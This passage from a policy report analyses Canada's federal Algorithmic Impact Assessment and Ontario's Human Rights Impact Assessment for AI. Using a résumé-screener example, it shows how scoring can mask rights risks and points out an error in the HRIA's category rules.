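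The review's proposals for the Directive went further than those for the questionnaire. The 2023 text already required departments to test data and models for "unintended biases" before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would have added tests for accuracy and human rights infringements. After launch, departments would have had to verify compliance with human rights obligations, record complaints and cases where staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems. The proposals would also have extended peer review to the AIA, letting an outsider question a department's answers.

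The final Directive differs from this draft. For example, Gender-based Analysis Plus moved from subsection 6.3.7 in the proposal to 6.3.8 in the current version. IAB Canada's summary suggests that the final Directive kept at least the monitoring for human rights in some form.

The questionnaire has also grown over a longer period. An older version published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions worth 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth 46. The algorithm section has since grown from two questions worth 6 points to nine worth 15. Some of the growth came from the third review, which added questions about the reasons for automation and the effects on people with disabilities.

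Although the federal assessment now has more questions about rights, impacts on people carry slightly less weight in the total. The impact section has gained 10 points since the older version, but its share of the maximum has fallen from 33% to 31% because other sections grew faster. The system section, which covers matters such as who developed the software and who is accountable for it, went from no points to 17.

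### Whether a low total can hide a serious problem

The main objection to adding all the scores together is that a system posing a grave risk to rights can still get a low total if its other scores are low. A system with the maximum score on every impact question and no other points would have 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is Level II. Adding every point for the algorithm and the type of decision would raise it only to 44%, still Level II. The highest possible rating for harm to rights therefore cannot, by itself, bring a system to the level at which a human must make the final decision. This may help explain why Tao found no published AIA with a high or very high rating.

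Suppose the department discovers before launch that its screener marks down women with employment gaps, and its revised answers add five risk points. The raw score rises to 95, or 56%, but the deduction lowers it to about 81, or 48%, so the screener remains at Level II. The deduction may have nothing to do with the problem, because the department could have earned most of its mitigation points for audit trails, privacy and security.

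Some of the Directive's requirements apply whatever the score. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, departments must test and monitor outcomes, offer people a way to challenge decisions, and consult their lawyers before development. The 2023 text also requires testing for unintended bias at every level. Even at Level I, the screener's owners would therefore have to look for the problem with employment gaps, and their lawyers could warn them that it might be unlawful.

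These requirements only partly address the objection. A department must look for discrimination, but a low score means fewer people can challenge its conclusions. Under the 2023 text, a Level I system needs no peer review and no Gender-based Analysis Plus, and neither Level I nor Level II needs the deputy head's approval. A minimum of Level III for any system rated "very high" for rights or equality would close much of this gap, but it would also give officials another reason to choose "high" instead.

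## How the Ontario assessment tests for discrimination

The HRIA takes an organisation through the legal reasoning for deciding whether a difference between groups is "justified", which the AIA leaves to officials to decide. Part A has 26 questions, and the pattern of "yes", "no" and "don't know" answers places a system in one of six categories. Part B has another 33 questions about reducing the risks, and neither part awards points.

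### Deciding whether a system is high risk

To answer the first four questions, the organisation describes the system's function, ranks its objectives, identifies whom the system could help or harm, and explains why it prefers AI to the alternatives. These answers do not affect the category, but they become useful later because an organisation that wants to defend a harmful system needs to show that it looked for other ways to reach the same goal.

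Questions 5 to 9 are about how the organisation will use the system. Question 5 is whether the system makes a decision or provides information that may influence one. Even a small step in a longer process counts, but the Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission exclude everyday tools such as text editors and navigation apps. Questions 6 to 9 are whether the system helps make decisions in an area that human rights law covers, such as employment or housing, whether it uses biometrics, whether it tracks behaviour, and whether it can influence or predict behaviour on a large scale, as a search engine can. A system that contributes to decisions and has any of these four features may be high risk.

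Questions 10 to 13 deal with the people affected. A system is high risk if it operates in an area with past concerns about discrimination, or if it could affect a historically disadvantaged group. The second condition is easy to meet, because nearly any system the public encounters will affect women, older people or people with disabilities. Most systems that help make decisions about people will therefore reach the next stage. If a system is not high risk, the organisation can stop after question 13.

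### Looking for differences between groups

The organisation answers the next group of questions after it has built the system but before it deploys it. Using test results, it first describes the people whom the system flags or makes decisions about. Three questions then identify differential treatment:

- Question 15 is whether the results differ by protected ground.
- Question 16 is whether the system relies on factors that correlate with a protected ground. The Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission list proxies that have turned up in real systems, including gaps in work experience (for women) and playing competitive sports (for men).
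- Question 17 is whether the system assigns people characteristics that are not in the data, or relies on a statistical model of human behaviour.

A "yes" to any of the three questions counts as differential treatment, even though some of the systems this covers may treat everyone alike. Software that predicts people's behaviour relies on a statistical model of it almost by definition, so its owner would have to answer "yes" to question 17 even if the results for men and women were identical. Question 16 combines "have you tested the system?" with "does it rely on correlated factors?" but provides only one set of boxes, so a team that tested carefully and found no proxies might still tick "yes".

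There is no fixed threshold for how large a difference must be. The pattern must be significant and not due to chance, but it need not affect every member of a group. For example, discriminating against pregnant women is discrimination against women, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time.

### Systems that the organisation cannot test

An employer that has never collected information on applicants' race cannot easily check whether its software treats racial groups differently. Organisations in this position use questions 18 and 19 to record which grounds they can and cannot test, whether they can test for combinations of grounds, and whether they could estimate the missing information or start collecting it.

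The Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission call this "a precarious position" for the owner of a high-risk system. They advise the owner to consider the same steps it would if the system did treat groups differently. An organisation cannot defend itself by arguing that its developers did not know about the discrimination, or that privacy law prevented it from finding out.

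By contrast, the AIA generally gives an unknown answer the lowest score, even on a question about risk. The Ontario rule gives organisations a reason to collect better data. But data on race or disability is sensitive, so collecting it to detect discrimination may create a privacy risk.

### Whether a difference is lawful

Differential treatment is not always discrimination, because discrimination also requires harm. The University of Waterloo's *AI Human Rights Impact Assessment for Educators* (2025), an adaptation of the HRIA, sets out the three-part test under Ontario's Human Rights Code. The person must have a protected characteristic, they must experience adverse treatment or impact in an area that the Code covers, and the characteristic must be a factor in that treatment or impact.

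Questions 20 to 22 apply this law in yes-or-no form. Question 20 is whether the system's purpose is to advance a historically disadvantaged group. Human rights law allows such "special programs", which include a counselling service exclusively for refugees who have experienced trauma and efforts to hire and promote women in technology.

Question 21 is about adverse impact. It covers people the system harms by leaving them out, such as job applicants who do not make a shortlist, and people it harms by including them, such as benefit claimants it wrongly flags for fraud.

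Question 22 is whether the organisation has a "justifiable reason" for the difference. The organisation needs evidence that using another system, or no system, would cause it undue hardship. Undue hardship is the point at which the duty to accommodate a person's needs ends, judged by cost, health and safety. The Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission stress that organisations must accept some hardship, and that their size and resources matter, so a federal department would find it harder to claim undue hardship because of cost than a shop with five employees. The organisation should also consider whether the system achieves its objective, whether the need for it outweighs the harm, and whether a system without AI would be enough.

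Under the HRIA, the defence for a difference between groups depends on hardship, so greater accuracy alone does not justify it. The commissions recommend legal advice on these questions and warn organisations not to assume that they qualify for an exception unless it is very clear that they do.

### Accommodation and children

Questions 23 to 26 apply to high-risk systems even if the organisation has found no differential treatment. The first two cover whether everyone can use the system and whether the organisation has tested it with diverse populations, including people with different disabilities. For example, a service that uses an app to decide which clients need help most urgently may have to offer another method to people who cannot use the app because of a disability or for religious reasons. The last two cover whether the system respects children's best interests and whether the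 organisation monitors it for harm to children.

An organisation that has not considered accommodation may be breaking the law, but the rules for the six categories do not use any of these four answers. A résumé screener that blind applicants could not use might therefore be placed in the category for systems with no differential treatment, if the organisation examined only the scores of people who managed to apply.

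### The six categories

| Category | Answers that lead to it | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| I. Not high risk | "No" to all the other risk questions, whatever the answer on decisions | Reassess every year and after meaningful changes |
| II. High risk, low stakes | Does not contribute to decisions, but has another risk factor | Monitor the system and how people use it |
| III. High risk, no differential treatment | Contributes to decisions and has another risk factor; "no" to questions 15–17 | Keep testing and use Part B |
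| IV. High risk, cannot assess | As III, but the organisation cannot properly test for differential treatment | Act as if the system treats groups differently, and improve the tests |
| V. High risk, exception applies | Differential treatment, and "yes" to one of questions 20–22 | Keep auditing and monitoring, and use Part B |
| VI. High risk, not justified | Differential treatment, and "no" to all of questions 20–22 | Consider limiting or abandoning the system, and follow all of Part B |

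The categories run from least to most concerning. An organisation cannot offset a problem with good answers on another subject, as it can with the AIA's levels, so strong privacy controls cannot move a discriminatory system out of category VI.

### The résumé screener and an error in the rules

The federal department's résumé screener is clearly high risk under the HRIA because it influences decisions about employment, an area with a history of discrimination, and affects disadvantaged groups. The AIA would place it at Level II or III, depending on its mitigation points. If testing shows that the screener marks down applicants with gaps in their work history and that fewer women reach the interview stage as a result, the department must answer "yes" to the HRIA's question on differential treatment.

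The screener is not part of a special program, so the answer to question 20 is "no". Losing the chance of a job is an adverse impact, so the answer to question 21 is "yes". The department could either tell the supplier to ignore employment gaps or have staff read the résumés, and neither would cause the department undue hardship, so the answer to question 22 is "no".

This is unjustified discrimination under the law as the HRIA explains it, so the screener belongs in category VI. But the HRIA's written rules put it in category V, among systems that fit "into an exception", because the department answered "yes" to one of the three questions. The table shows where the rules are wrong.

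| Question | Answer that suggests the difference is lawful | Answer that the note below the question treats as lawful | Answer that leads to category V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20. Special program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 21. Adverse impact | No | No | Yes |
| 22. Justifiable reason | Yes | No | Yes |

The rule for category V treats "yes" as the favourable answer to all three questions, although a "yes" on adverse impact means the system harms people. Category VI requires "no" to all three, so a system can reach the most serious category only if its owner has answered that it has no adverse impact. The note below question 22 also mistakenly describes a difference as probably not discrimination when the organisation has no justifiable reason for it.

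The error also weakens the cautious rule for systems that an organisation cannot test. Under category IV, those systems move to category V if the organisation answers "yes" to any of the same three questions, so an untested system that could harm people would qualify for the exception.

As of June 2026, the page where the Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission publish the HRIA listed only the November 2024 version. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Celebrating 65 years of advancing human rights in Ontario* (2026) presents the HRIA as a current resource and does not mention a revision. The French edition, the Law Commission of Ontario's *Évaluation de l’impact de l’intelligence artificielle sur les droits de la personne* (2025), repeats both mistakes. Its rule for category VI refers to a "no" on questions 20, 21 *or* 22, so the screener would seem to fit categories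 V and VI at once. The English edition also makes a smaller mistake in telling owners of category IV systems to follow the steps for category IV, which the French edition corrects to category VI.

If the screener is put in the wrong category, the department would not see the advice to consider limiting or abandoning the software. A human rights lawyer would probably notice the mistake, and the commissions recommend that an expert check the category. An organisation without such an expert is more likely to follow the rules as written. Until the commissions correct the rules, the safest reading is that a harmful difference belongs in category VI unless the system serves a special program or the organisation has a justifiable reason.

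### What Part B covers

Part B is a list of questions that also serve as suggestions. The first questions cover the organisation's internal procedures, such as how often a team will review the system, who has the authority to fix a problem, and whether whistleblowers are protected.

The questions on disclosure cover whether the organisation has told the people affected about the system, and what it has published. The published material could include the factors the system uses, the weight it gives them, the category of risk and the completed assessment.

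The data questions cover accuracy, privacy and whether the data represent the people the system will affect. The Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission give an example close to the department's screener. If a company's workforce is mostly white men and it trains software on its successful candidates, the software will select people who resemble them. Other questions are about whether the organisation can explain individual decisions and about synthetic data, which developers generate artificially and sometimes use to correct for bias in real data.

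The organisation considers whether it consulted the communities that the system might harm, gave them enough time and information to respond, and used their feedback. Unlike the AIA, the HRIA gives no points for consultation, so an organisation cannot improve its result by holding a token meeting.

In the final questions, the organisation reports whether it has audited the system for discrimination, whether an independent third party did the audit, and whether anyone has tried "red-teaming", which means trying to make the system produce biased results. The organisation also chooses a fairness metric, a statistical measure of how a system treats different groups, and explains why that metric is appropriate.

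### Why there is no score or pass mark

The choice of metric can change the result. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the department, and the screener selects 65 men and 35 women for interviews. *Demographic parity* requires the same selection rate for each group, and the screener fails because it selects 6.5% of the men and 3.5% of the women. *Equal opportunity* requires qualified people in each group to have the same chance of selection. If the department counts 130 of the men and 70 of the women as qualified, and everyone selected is qualified, the screener passes because it selects half of the qualified people in each group.

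But the department may have decided who is qualified based on whom it hired in the past. If its managers used to reject people with employment gaps, the test would treat many capable women as unqualified and miss the discrimination. The Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission therefore tell organisations to use metrics only in addition to a human rights analysis.

Lindsay and Thomas also explain that Canadian law does not recognise any percentage of discrimination as acceptable, and a pass mark would imply that some percentage is. They describe the six categories and the advice in Part B as a compromise with people who wanted a score or a licence. An organisation gets a result it can act on, but no certificate to show a tribunal.

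The categories do not measure how many people a system affects or how badly. Software that slightly lowers the scores of a few applicants could be in the same category, VI, as software that rejects thousands. An organisation with 20 systems in category VI would have to work out for itself which one to fix first. The AIA's score takes some account of the number of clients and the duration of the effects.

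### Is the assessment too narrow?

Some human rights experts objected to limiting the HRIA to discrimination. Biometric surveillance by the police, for example, can threaten privacy, freedom of association and free speech. An article in Lawfare places freedom of expression among the rights AI is likely to affect most, partly because social media companies use algorithms to decide which posts to take down.

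Lindsay and Thomas give four reasons for the limit. Many other assessments already cover privacy and data security but don't cover discrimination thoroughly. An assessment of every right might be too general or too long to be effective. Some of the missing rights bind only governments, but the HRIA is also for companies. Finally, the limit kept the project within the OHRC's mandate and Ontario human rights law.

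The need for a manageable length is the most convincing of these reasons. Other assessments help with privacy, but an organisation could complete a privacy assessment and a data security assessment without considering free expression. The Ontario assessment could also have addressed the difference between public and private bodies by adding a few questions for governments only.

The gap matters most for police use of AI. A police force might scan the crowd at every protest with facial recognition that worked equally well on everyone. One HRIA question would identify the use of biometrics as a risk, and the explanation of that question mentions surveillance, free speech and association. But no later question covers whether the cameras would keep people away from protests.

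In January 2026, the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) and Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner partly filled the gap by releasing joint principles on reliability, safety, privacy, human rights, transparency and accountability. The OHRC describes the principles and the HRIA together as "a comprehensive suite of resources". An organisation that uses both will at least consider privacy and safety, although principles are less specific than a questionnaire.

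### Is one assessment suitable for everyone?

Critics also worried that a general tool would burden small organisations. Lindsay and Thomas reply that organisations can adapt the HRIA, and that all of them already have to uphold human rights.

The University of Waterloo guide adapts the HRIA for teachers. Its author found the HRIA valuable but thought it would be difficult to apply in education. The guide includes a short introduction, sample cases and questions about whether a tool will improve learning. It also identifies uses that are particularly risky in a classroom, such as grading. Teachers can use it without having to adapt questions about policing or banking, but someone with the necessary expertise had to do that work first.

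The HRIA makes some allowance for small organisations. They can stop the assessment early if a system is not high risk, and not every expert has to attend every meeting. A small firm could also cite its limited resources as part of an argument that an alternative would cause undue hardship.

The burden still depends mainly on what the system does. A company with ten employees that buys résumé-screening software faces the same questions as a federal department, and may lack access to the software's training data or money for a lawyer. Its existing duty not to discriminate does not make the assessment cheaper. A version for small employers, with the software supplier's answers already filled in, would help more. This is possible because the HRIA also calls for suppliers to complete an assessment before they sell their products.
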